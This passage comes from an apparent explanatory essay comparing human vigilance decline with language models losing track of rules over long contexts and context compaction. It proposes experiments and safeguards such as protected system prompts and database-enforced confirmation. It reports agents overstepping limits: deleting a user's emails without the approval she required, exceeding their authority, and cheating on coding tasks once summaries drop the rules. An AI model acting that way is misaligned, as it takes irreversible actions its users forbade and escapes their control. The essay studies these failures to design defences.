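People report fewer signals when signals are rare, but Llama-3.3-70B, when screening papers in batches, included more papers where relevant ones were scarce. This is weak evidence against a shared response to rarity.

The only clear similarity between people and models is that both make more errors when distractors resemble the target. People respond to lures, and models lose accuracy when other passages resemble the one they need. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because any detector, such as a smoke alarm near a toaster, does worse when non-signals look like signals.

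Earlier answers affect a model differently because they remain in its input. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) traced this influence inside several models. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing a particular component of the model's internal state at its first answer cut that answer's influence on the next to 36 percent of its original strength, while removing a random component left it unchanged. The influence therefore depended largely on something specific the model computed from the text, not on a general loss of function.

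This kind of carry-over can look like fatigue. In some of Mao's runs, Llama 3.1 8B output unprompted figures for its own confidence, which dropped step by step as the tool calls accumulated. A similar drop in a person might well be a sign of tiredness, but the model may only have been continuing a falling series of numbers already in its context.

### The reset argument

The main argument against a shared mechanism has four premises and a conclusion:

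1. The probabilities that a standard model assigns to its next token depend only on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its context.
2. The weights do not change while the model is in use.
3. A fresh copy given the same context will therefore behave the same way, so elapsed time and past work can affect a model only through the text they leave behind.
4. A person's state changes during a watch in ways that the record of events does not contain.
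5. Those changes therefore cannot be what makes a model decline.

The claim that only weights and context matter has minor exceptions. Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, so two copies can give different answers even though the probabilities are the same. Servers that handle many requests together may also round numbers slightly differently each time, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Neither effect grows as a run goes on. Some models carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, but a fresh copy that reads the same text will compute the same summary.

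The assumption that weights stay fixed is more serious. Bansal and colleagues briefly retrained part of a model on the document it was reading, and a fresh copy of the original model would not have those changes. A system that kept updating its weights during a run could, in principle, decline with the number of judgements it made. If 98 percent of its answers were "no" and each answer slightly adjusted the weights, it might become more inclined to say "no", even with a cleared context. This tendency would be much closer to a human habit than anything in a standard model.

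Many assistants keep notes from earlier sessions, and these remain after the conversation is cleared. If the notes reach the model as text, they are part of its context, and a fresh copy given the same notes will behave the same way. Resetting such a system therefore requires clearing the notes too.

There is good evidence that people change in ways the record does not contain. Sharpe and Tyndall cite research showing that brief episodes of sleep and lapses of attention become more frequent with time on task, even in people who have had enough sleep. They also cite evidence that some brain cells adapt to continued activity and need periods of recovery. Some of their other evidence is less relevant. For example, attention fluctuates several times a second, which may explain why nobody attends continuously but not why people do worse after half an hour.

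The argument is sound for standard models, but it is easy to conclude too much from it, because an exact copy of a tired person, with every brain cell in the same state, would presumably also behave like the original. People and models both carry something forward from earlier work. A model carries forward text, which anyone can read, edit or delete, while a person also carries forward changes in the body and brain that no log of the watch records.

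The argument therefore rules out tiredness, boredom and adapting brain cells as causes of a standard model's decline. Causes that work through the record of past events remain possible. An observer who has seen 500 ordinary events may reasonably expect another, and a model with 500 ordinary events in its context may likewise predict another. If the two declines share a specific cause, learned expectation is the best candidate, although the results on rarity so far do not support it.

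Mao uses the human research in a way that fits these limits. Mao took from it the idea that a model might respond differently to a failure as failures became rarer, but did not assume the same cause, because the vigilance decrement has "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor." Borrowing a hypothesis this way is reasonable because it suggests an experiment that model researchers might not have thought of, and the result can be judged without relying on the human research.

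### Adapting to what usually matters

The two declines could still share a more general cause. People and models may do worse on things that have rarely mattered because learning has fitted them to what usually matters.

Salvatore and colleagues make this case for memory. They draw on rational analysis, an approach in psychology that explains behaviour as a good solution to the demands people face. On this view, favouring the start and end of a list is an adaptation rather than a flaw. They tested this by changing what their models had to recall in training, and the recall curves changed as they expected. This is evidence of convergence with human memory, but recalling a list is a different task from monitoring.

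A similar argument may apply to vigilance. An observer whose mind wanders from an empty display usually misses nothing, and Lupiáñez and colleagues point out that mind wandering may even help people consolidate memories and think creatively. It could therefore be a sensible policy in general, even if it has serious consequences on the rare occasion when a signal appears.

Economists have a precise version of this idea called rational inattention. It assumes that information is costly and that people gather only as much as is worth the cost. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, showed that such a person chooses action i with probability

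P_i = P⁰_i e^(u_i/λ) / Σ P⁰_j e^(u_j/λ)

Here u_i is the action's payoff in the actual situation, and λ is the cost of a unit of information, measured by how much it reduces the person's uncertainty. P⁰_i is the prior probability that the person chooses the action, averaged over all the situations that might arise. As λ rises, choices depend more on the prior and less on the payoffs.

With two options, as on a watch, the formula becomes simpler. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) gives it as

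P = b e^(u/λ) / (1 − b + b e^(u/λ))

where b is the prior probability of reporting a signal and u is how much more reporting would pay than saying nothing. Suppose a correct verdict is worth r and a wrong one nothing, so that u is r for a signal and −r for a non-signal. If a share p of events are signals, working out the best b shows that the observer should pay attention only when

e^(r/λ) > (1 − p) / p

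Otherwise the best policy is to ignore the display and report nothing. On Mackworth's clock, where one event in 150 was a signal, r would have to be at least five times λ. The table shows the theory's predictions when 2 percent of events are signals.

| Value of a correct verdict (r/λ) | Hit rate | Errors per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 20 |
| 4 | 10% | 18 |
| 5 | 67% | 6.7 |
| 6 | 88% | 2.5 |

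Errors fall abruptly as the stakes rise. The table can also describe a decline during a watch. If attention took a quarter more effort as the observer grew bored, r/λ would fall from 5 to 4 and hits would fall from 67 to 10 percent. But this theory, like depletion theory, is hard to refute because it can explain a large drop by a small change in a quantity that nobody can measure directly (here, λ).

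The formula has the same form as the one a language model uses to turn scores into probabilities, and *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) sets out a mathematical connection between the two. The resemblance is weak evidence of a common cause because, as Matějka and McKay note, the same kind of formula also follows from quite different assumptions about choice and appears in physics.

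The bigger difficulty is that a standard model has no obvious counterpart to λ while it runs. It does much the same amount of calculation on each token however much depends on the answer, so it saves nothing by ignoring an item. Extended reasoning is a partial exception, because a model can write more before answering some questions than others. During training, a model has limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever reduces errors most. The stakes that shape a model may therefore be the rewards it received in training rather than anything in a user's prompt.

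### Whether stated stakes change a model's errors

Offering models money or threatening them has little effect on how accurately they answer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that neither tips nor threats meaningfully changed scores on difficult tests, although results on individual questions sometimes changed a lot. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, offered money to 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found no detectable effect. The models already got every addition problem right, but they counted zeros in a table correctly only 27 percent of the time, so they had plenty of room to improve on that task. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that emotional appeals also had little effect, changing accuracy by less than 2 percent.

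In one experiment, higher stakes made a language model's choices less consistent, the opposite of what rational inattention predicts. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave a Qwen model a series of hypothetical decisions about money and scored how well its choices fitted a single set of preferences, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. For choices involving risk, the score was 0.93 with stakes multiplied by 10, 0.90 at 100 times and 0.80 at 1,000 times.

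Models may not care about money, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured what each of seven models preferred. They asked the models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and the choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with 94 percent accuracy. Then they had the models write essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations. If a piece won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

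The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference. A panel of other models, which did not know the stakes, chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 percent of the time, about what chance would give. Urging the models to do well had a much larger effect. The judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 percent of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urged models also wrote longer pieces, which the judges tended to like, so length may explain some of the gain.

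People showed nearly the reverse pattern. Urging observers to be attentive did not improve their performance on Mackworth's clock test, while Robison and colleagues list several experiments in which rewards improved vigilance. The comparison is rough because the model results concern writing and the human results concern detection. Still, it suggests that an exhortation works on a model as an instruction about what to produce, rather than by motivating it.

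Discouragement also works like an instruction to do less. In Nahum, Sklar and colleagues' *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), five older models did worse when told that a task was meaningless or that there was "no point in trying hard." Encouraging messages, including the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, but a model that follows instructions should do less when the prompt discourages effort, whether or not it has anything like motivation.

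Stated consequences can change a model's criterion. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether chatbot responses were safe. In some runs, they also told the models that low scores would lead to the chatbot being retrained. The table shows d′ and c calculated from their published percentages, with subtly harmful responses as signals and safe ones as non-signals.

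| Judge | d′, no consequence | d′, retraining | c, no consequence | c, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The judges' threshold for calling a response unsafe rose, but their ability to tell harmful responses from safe ones barely changed. They also did not become more cautious in another version, where a high score would lead to the chatbot's release to millions of people, which should make a missed danger more serious. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23.3 percent of the subtly harmful responses in that version, down from 33.1 percent.

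Most of this evidence therefore goes against the idea that stating the stakes reduces a model's errors. It does not show whether doing so would slow a decline, because none of these experiments compared early and late performance in a long run. Robison and colleagues explain that if attention runs out, a reward might improve performance throughout a watch but should not make the decline less steep.

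### An experiment to decide between the explanations

A decisive experiment would give people and models the same task and separately vary factors that usually change together. Gyles and colleagues' computer network task would suit both, because its events are sets of numbers that people can read on a screen and models can read as text. The average of the numbers would vary across events from clearly normal to clearly an attack, and participants would report any average above a stated limit. Models would have to answer in one word, without a calculator or written reasoning. Researchers would use pilot tests to adjust the difficulty so that people and models performed about equally well at the start.

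Events would come 40 times a minute, as in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, so a full run of 1,200 events would take a person half an hour. The design would cross four factors:

- The number of judgements would be 200 or 1,200.
- The context would be short, with only the last 20 events and answers, or long, with material equal to a full run. In long contexts with only 200 judgements, network notes that needed no verdict would make up the difference. People would see the same material in a log beside the display.
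- The rule defining an attack would be at the start, in the middle or at the end of that material.
- Attacks would make up 2 or 20 percent of events.

This gives 24 combinations. At a 2 percent signal rate, a full run contains only 24 attacks, or 12 in each half, which is too few to learn much from a single run. Two hundred runs would provide 2,400 attacks in each half.

Halfway through the full runs, one group would continue as before. A second would pause for half an hour and keep the log. A third would continue without a break, but with the log cleared and the rule repeated. In a fourth, a new observer would read the log and take over. For a model, this means giving the same text to a new copy. The new person would know what had happened during the watch without having sat through it, so this group would let researchers separate the effects of the record from those of doing the work.

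Researchers would then fit the same psychometric curve to people and models before and after the halfway point, to estimate the criterion (m), the loss of precision (s), the lapse rate (ℓ) and the guess rate (g). They can already estimate sensitivity and criterion separately for current models. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna Pro with users who disagreed with it, and counted giving way as a hit if the user was right and a false alarm if the user was wrong. The model's sensitivity (d′) was 1.72 both when the user appealed to authority and when the user kept insisting, but its criterion (c) fell from 0.73 in the first case to −0.07 in the second. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same two measures for models that check other systems' recommendations.

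A final comparison would test rational inattention by making every correct verdict worth ten times as many points. The best criterion depends on the ratio between the points lost by a miss and by a false alarm, so multiplying both by ten should not change m. If observers attend more closely when more points are at stake, ℓ or s should fall instead.

| Hypothesis | Prediction for people | Prediction for models |
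|---|---|---|
| Work wears both down | A pause helps, and a fresh observer does better even after reading the log | The same |
| Both learn from the record that signals are rare | The criterion becomes stricter with 2 percent attacks, a pause does not help, and a fresh observer who has read the log starts out strict | The same, but clearing the log undoes the change |
| The causes are separate | Lapses increase with the number of judgements and decrease after a pause, whatever is in the log | Errors depend on context length and where the rule is, and the number of judgements has no effect of its own |
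| Both adjust their effort to the stakes | Fewer lapses or greater precision when verdicts are worth more | The same |

The hypothesis that work wears down both humans and models already looks doubtful, because a standard model cannot recover during a pause that leaves its context unchanged. If one appeared to recover, the software would be the first thing to check. Testing the effect of a pause is still worthwhile for systems that update their weights or memory.

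The other hypotheses could each be partly right. People might lapse more because they have been watching for a long time, and become stricter because of what they have learned from the events. A model might share only the change in criterion. Existing evidence suggests that lapses and position effects most likely have separate causes, though learned expectations could still affect both people and models.

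A rise in ℓ suggests that a human observer did not process some events. In a model, it means only that some answers did not depend on the average of the numbers, which could also happen if the model had drifted to another rule, as Gemma did in the letter-matching test. The monitoring task could help to tell a lapse from a change of rule if it included some events on which the likely wrong rules, such as reporting an attack whenever the last number is high, give different answers.

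## Where to place safety-critical information for people and for models

The designer of a monitoring shift cannot time a real signal to arrive while the operator is fresh. The choices available are how long people watch, what they learn about how often signals occur, and how noticeable signals are. With a model, the designer can also choose where in the context to put a written rule.

### Remedies for a human watch

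Watches have to be very short to avoid much of the vigilance decrement. If at least half of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes, as Teichner estimated, cutting a two-hour watch to one hour avoids little of it. Under European Union aviation rules, baggage screeners should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then stop for at least 10. Hemmerich and colleagues report that breaks restore performance fully in some experiments and partly in others, and that people do better when they control the pace of events. Screeners have some of that control if they can stop the conveyor belt.

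Feedback also helped observers in Mackworth's clock test, but in real monitoring nobody knows which signals the observer missed. Inserting test signals makes feedback possible. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it.

Test signals should also make observers less strict, because they make signals more common. Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a weapon, and test images raise the share of bags with a real or fictional threat to one in 50. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best β falls from about 100,000 to 49. For a screener with a d′ of 3, the best criterion falls from 3.8 to 1.3, and the share of threats caught rises from 1 to 58 percent, but the screener also searches about one harmless bag in 400.

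Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people missed far more targets when 1 or 2 percent of images contained one than when half did, because they shifted their criterion and required more evidence before reporting a target. After brief retraining with frequent targets and full feedback, people kept a better criterion even when targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

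Field data show that test signals do not eliminate the decrement. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) analyzed four months of airport screeners' responses to test images of fictional threats. Screeners caught fewer of these threats on longer shifts with many bags per minute, and on these busy shifts the decline appeared within the first 10 minutes. All the screeners saw test images, so the study could not measure how much worse they would have done without them. The analysis also used only hits, so it cannot distinguish whether screeners became less willing to report a threat, lapsed more or saw less well.

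Designers can also change the signal instead of the observer. Hemmerich and colleagues report steeper declines when signals are hard to notice, and better performance with sounds than with images. Detections do not seem to decline when signals stay on, so an alert should also continue until someone responds.

False alarms limit the usefulness of alerts. A detector might catch 95 percent of signals and wrongly sound for 5 percent of other events. If one event in 150 is a signal, as on Mackworth's clock, only about one alert in nine is real. People who learn this have good reason to ignore the alerts.

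### Underused rules and missing rules

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, told an AI agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails from her inbox. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools such as an email program.) Yue said afterwards that she had to run to her Mac mini.

A rule like Yue's can fail because it is still in the context but has too little influence on what the model does, or because it is no longer in the context. A reminder to "follow the rules above" might help in the first case but is useless in the second. A developer can tell which happened by searching the context as it stood when the agent acted, whereas a psychologist cannot search an observer's memory.

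*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) shows directly that a model can underuse an instruction that is still in its context. Two small Qwen models were told to answer only in French and wrote 2,048 tokens each time. When researchers increased the attention to this instruction inside the models, without changing the text, the share of replies entirely in French rose from 31 to 94 percent for the smaller model and from 84 to at least 94 percent for the larger one.

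When the larger model had to keep writing to a fixed length, the extra attention had a side effect. Between 56 and 69 percent of the model's replies drifted into talking about the instruction, up from 19 percent. In eight-turn conversations (a turn is one message and the model's reply), the benefit was also too small to distinguish from chance, with 32 conversations per condition.

### Prohibitions that fade during a conversation

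In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (April 2026), Gamage tested whether 12 models kept following rules as a conversation grew, using 4,416 runs. Each model helped engineers investigate a website failure. On the second turn it read a policy file with eight rules about the form of its replies. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the engineers asked for a long report, and a program checked it against every rule.

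In some runs, the context also contained descriptions of 20 extra software tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed four of the rules. Each figure is based on 30 reports.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
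| No bullet points (extra tools in context) | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |

An operator who checked only for the incident number would have seen no problem, even though the model was breaking the bullet-point rule in most of its reports. But the paper's results are narrower than its title. Mistral continued to follow its bans on "however" and the first person. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60 to 10 percent, while its compliance with the other four prohibitions stayed at 90 percent or above. At every length, Qwen also ended fewer than half of its reports with a required tag. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout.

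Gamage considers two explanations. The first is that attention to the policy file is diluted as the text grows, and the model reverts to its default behavior. The second is that the model copies its own earlier replies. A reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, but a reply without bullet points doesn't visibly show that it followed a rule. Once bullet points appear, the model can copy those too.

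Gamage favors dilution as the explanation, partly because the amount of text predicted failures across the models better than the number of turns did. The Mistral figures fit this explanation poorly. At turn 5, the extra tools made the context almost five times as long and compliance was lower, but from turn 10 onwards the tools made little difference to compliance.

Gamage also argues that if models were copying their earlier replies, they would have followed the requirements reliably from the start, which they did not. But copying should increase as replies accumulate. That would fit the runs without the extra tools, where Nemotron 120B included the incident number in 37 percent of reports at turn 5 and 100 percent at turn 25. The study cannot settle which explanation is right. Gamage suggests rerunning the late turns with a history of perfect replies written in, which would separate the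 two.

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found nearly the opposite pattern. Three models had to follow a formatting rule while doing another task in the same reply. Adding a math problem did little to reduce compliance with bans on particular words. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply, including a 50-point drop for DeepSeek-V3.1 on a required closing phrase. Each type of rule had only six examples, so the exact figures are uncertain.

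Copying could explain why the studies differ, because a model writing a single reply has no earlier replies to imitate. The requirement that Qwen failed in Gamage's study also concerned the end of the reply. Whether a rule says "always" or "never" is therefore a poor guide to how long a model will follow it. Both studies used formatting rules, and Gamage notes that rules about real actions, such as never revealing a password, may fade at a different rate.

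### Rules that disappear in a summary

When an agent's context is nearly full, the software usually replaces it with a summary so the agent can continue. This is called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on Yue's experience. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." The software compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and the user then sent a message such as "continue."

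Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the approval rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent).

Wang and colleagues also inserted rules into other long conversations and agent records. On average, the summaries kept 17 percent of the rules. Placing a rule late in the context usually helped, probably because it was closer to the request for a summary. Labeling a rule as important also helped, and in one case raised retention from 24 to 38 percent.

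More constraints are lost when a context is compacted repeatedly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, which banned copying the original, using the internet and building on the original's code. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist.

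On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. This difference may explain some of the rise in omissions over successive compactions, if the models that omitted more rules also compacted more often.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6 percent of users' instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover what it is building from its own files, but a rule about how to behave may exist only in the conversation. Compacting more often had no measurable effect on the task scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a developer who watches only task scores would not notice the loss.

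The missing rules did not start the cheating in this study, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even lead agents to omit the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that a missing rule causes violations. Seven models received a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later a request that would break it. None broke the rule while it was fully visible in their context. After the context was compacted once, they broke it 30 percent of the time. Models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47 percent of the time.

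Chen sorted 81 of the compacted runs by whether the summary still contained the rule, based on a majority vote of three other models. There were no violations in the 18 runs whose summaries kept the rule, and a 40 percent violation rate in the other 63. With only 18 runs, a true rate as high as 15 percent could still produce no violations. But Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 60 percent of the time when the summary left them out, and never when Chen put them back into the same summary.

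Which model writes the summary can matter more than which model acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek-V4.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries that kept the limits on an agent's authority with summaries that omitted them, in simulated office and technical jobs. Agents exceeded their authority in none of 100 runs when the summary kept the limits and in 87 of 100 when it omitted them. The researchers chose four jobs with high failure rates for this comparison. Across all ten jobs in that part of the study, the rate without the limits was 62 percent.

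Compacting earlier may not preserve more rules, because summaries of short contexts keep more but each rule has to survive more of them. On one set of agent records, Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000 tokens kept about 90 percent of rules, while gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent at 100,000 tokens. If a rule has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of ten small compactions, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, about the same as the 36 percent at 100,000 tokens.

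It is safer to keep rules separate from the summary. Chen's software stored each rule separately and restored it word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. The agents did not become overcautious, since they completed 99 percent of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any rules to a running list. Appending that list to the summary raised accuracy on two-option test questions from about 54 percent, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 percent.

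### One rule in five places

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's customer records and has a rule never to delete records without confirmation. The rule is 50 tokens long. The software compacts the context after turns 121 and 242. At turn 248, the agent has found 4,000 records that look like duplicates, and the natural next step is to delete them.

| Where the developer puts the rule | What the agent has in its context at turn 248 | Tokens spent on the rule |
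|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | The rule, if compaction spared it | 50 |
| At both ends of the opening prompt | The same, because both copies are equally old | 100 |
| At the start and every 10 turns | Perhaps no rule, because the last reminder came at turn 240 | 1,250 |
| At the start and before each deletion | A fresh copy next to the decision | 50, plus 50 per attempt |
| At the start and in the database software | The rule may be gone, but the software blocks the deletion | 50 |

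If the rule appears once, the type of message it is in matters most. Many agents have a system prompt, which is text from the developer that comes before the conversation. Some software leaves this prompt intact during compaction. Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a protected system prompt, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user message and by 45 when it was in the agent's stored notes.

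A protected rule can still be underused, and the laboratories give different advice on where to put instructions. OpenAI's help page recommends putting them at the beginning of the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting documents of 20,000 tokens or more near the top, with the instructions and question below them. An older version of Anthropic's guide mentioned tests in which putting the question at the end improved response quality by up to 30 percent. This advice is mainly about getting a good answer to one prompt, so it offers little guidance on a rule that has to hold for 248 turns.

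The best place also depends on the model. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models up to 160 rules, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 160 rules, two models did better with one placement, two did better with the other, and one did equally well with both. Once there were 80 rules, no model followed all of them in a reply. This is partly because even rare slips add up over 80 rules. Still, a rule about deletion should not share a prompt with dozens of rules about style.

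Repeating the rule at both ends suits a single long prompt. In Mittal's study, putting the rule under a prominent heading and adding a closing reminder raised compliance from 67–88 percent to 90–100 percent. The reminder may not account for the whole increase, because those prompts also left out a writing task that the others contained. In the database example, the second copy is no longer at the end once the conversation continues, so the software would have to add it to every new message to keep it there.

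Regular reminders keep a rule close to the model's current turn. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, but did not test this. Those intervals are based on when compliance drops below 50 percent, which is far too late for a rule about deleting data. A fixed schedule can also leave the agent without the rule after a compaction, as in the example, where it could go from turn 243 to turn 249 without it. Restating the rule after every compaction would prevent this.

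Repeating the whole rule is probably better than referring back to it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared the two in conversations where a model had to stay in character. Repeating the full description worked slightly better than asking the model to reflect on it, although the difference was not reliable at each level of intensity taken separately. A reference would also fail if compaction had removed the rule from the context.

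Restating the rule just before a deletion puts it where the model is most likely to use it. When Wang and colleagues placed a rule directly before a test question, models chose correctly 94 to 98 percent of the time. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. Wording may explain some of the remaining 13, because an agent told not to act until the user says so could take "continue" as permission. A rule that requires confirmation should therefore state what counts as confirmation.

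To restate the rule at the right moment, the software has to intercept the delete command, show the agent the rule and ask it to decide again. This adds little overhead, but the agent still makes the decision. If it wrongly goes ahead 2 percent of the time and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one unapproved deletion over 20 such decisions is 33 percent.

Software outside the model can take the decision away from the agent. For example, the database can require a one-time code, which only a person can issue, before it deletes anything. This protection works whether the agent has underused the rule or lost it. Ying and colleagues found that agents with the limits in view still took an available forbidden action in 9 percent of 300 runs. They found no violations in 600 runs where the forbidden action was unavailable, even though the limits were missing in half of those runs.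 That result is true almost by definition, since an agent can't take an unavailable action, and this kind of protection is dependable for the same reason.

Someone has to build the check and make sure it covers every route to the same result, such as overwriting records with blanks or deleting them through a script. The check also works only for rules that a program can test. A program can require a code, but it cannot easily verify that the agent described the 4,000 records fairly when requesting one. The agent should still have the rule in its context, so that it asks for confirmation instead of hitting the block and perhaps trying another route.

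For deletion, it makes sense to put the rule in a protected system prompt, restate it when the agent tries to delete, and have the database enforce it. Reminders every few turns add little to these measures. They are more useful for rules that apply to every reply and that no program can check, such as a rule against giving medical advice.

### Which human remedies carry over to models

A warning that interrupts at the moment of action works for both people and models, though for different reasons. An alarm brings back the attention of someone who has drifted off, while a warning added to a model's context puts the information close to the point where the model makes its decision. Neither then has to rely on information from hours earlier.

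Rest can help human monitors, but a pause does not help a standard model because its context stays the same. Starting a fresh context can help, but only if the software adds the safety rule again. A reset that leaves out the rule could do more harm than no reset.

Test signals can measure the performance of models as well as people. A developer can copy the agent's context at turn 248, let the copy continue with a fake database, and see whether it tries to delete anything. The original agent continues with no trace of the test in its context. Nobody can test a human screener this way, because the person remembers the test and may behave differently afterwards.

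Enforcing confirmation also gives the approver a new monitoring task. If an agent sends 300 deletion requests a day and two are mistaken, the signal probability is one in 150, the same as on Mackworth's clock. The approver is likely to start letting some requests through without really reading them and to become reluctant to object.

The remedies for human vigilance decrement apply to the person approving the requests. The software can send fewer requests by making small deletions reversible and asking only about the rest. It can put the consequences at the top of each request, for example "4,000 customer records". It can also occasionally insert a mistaken request as a test and tell the approver immediately if they approve it.
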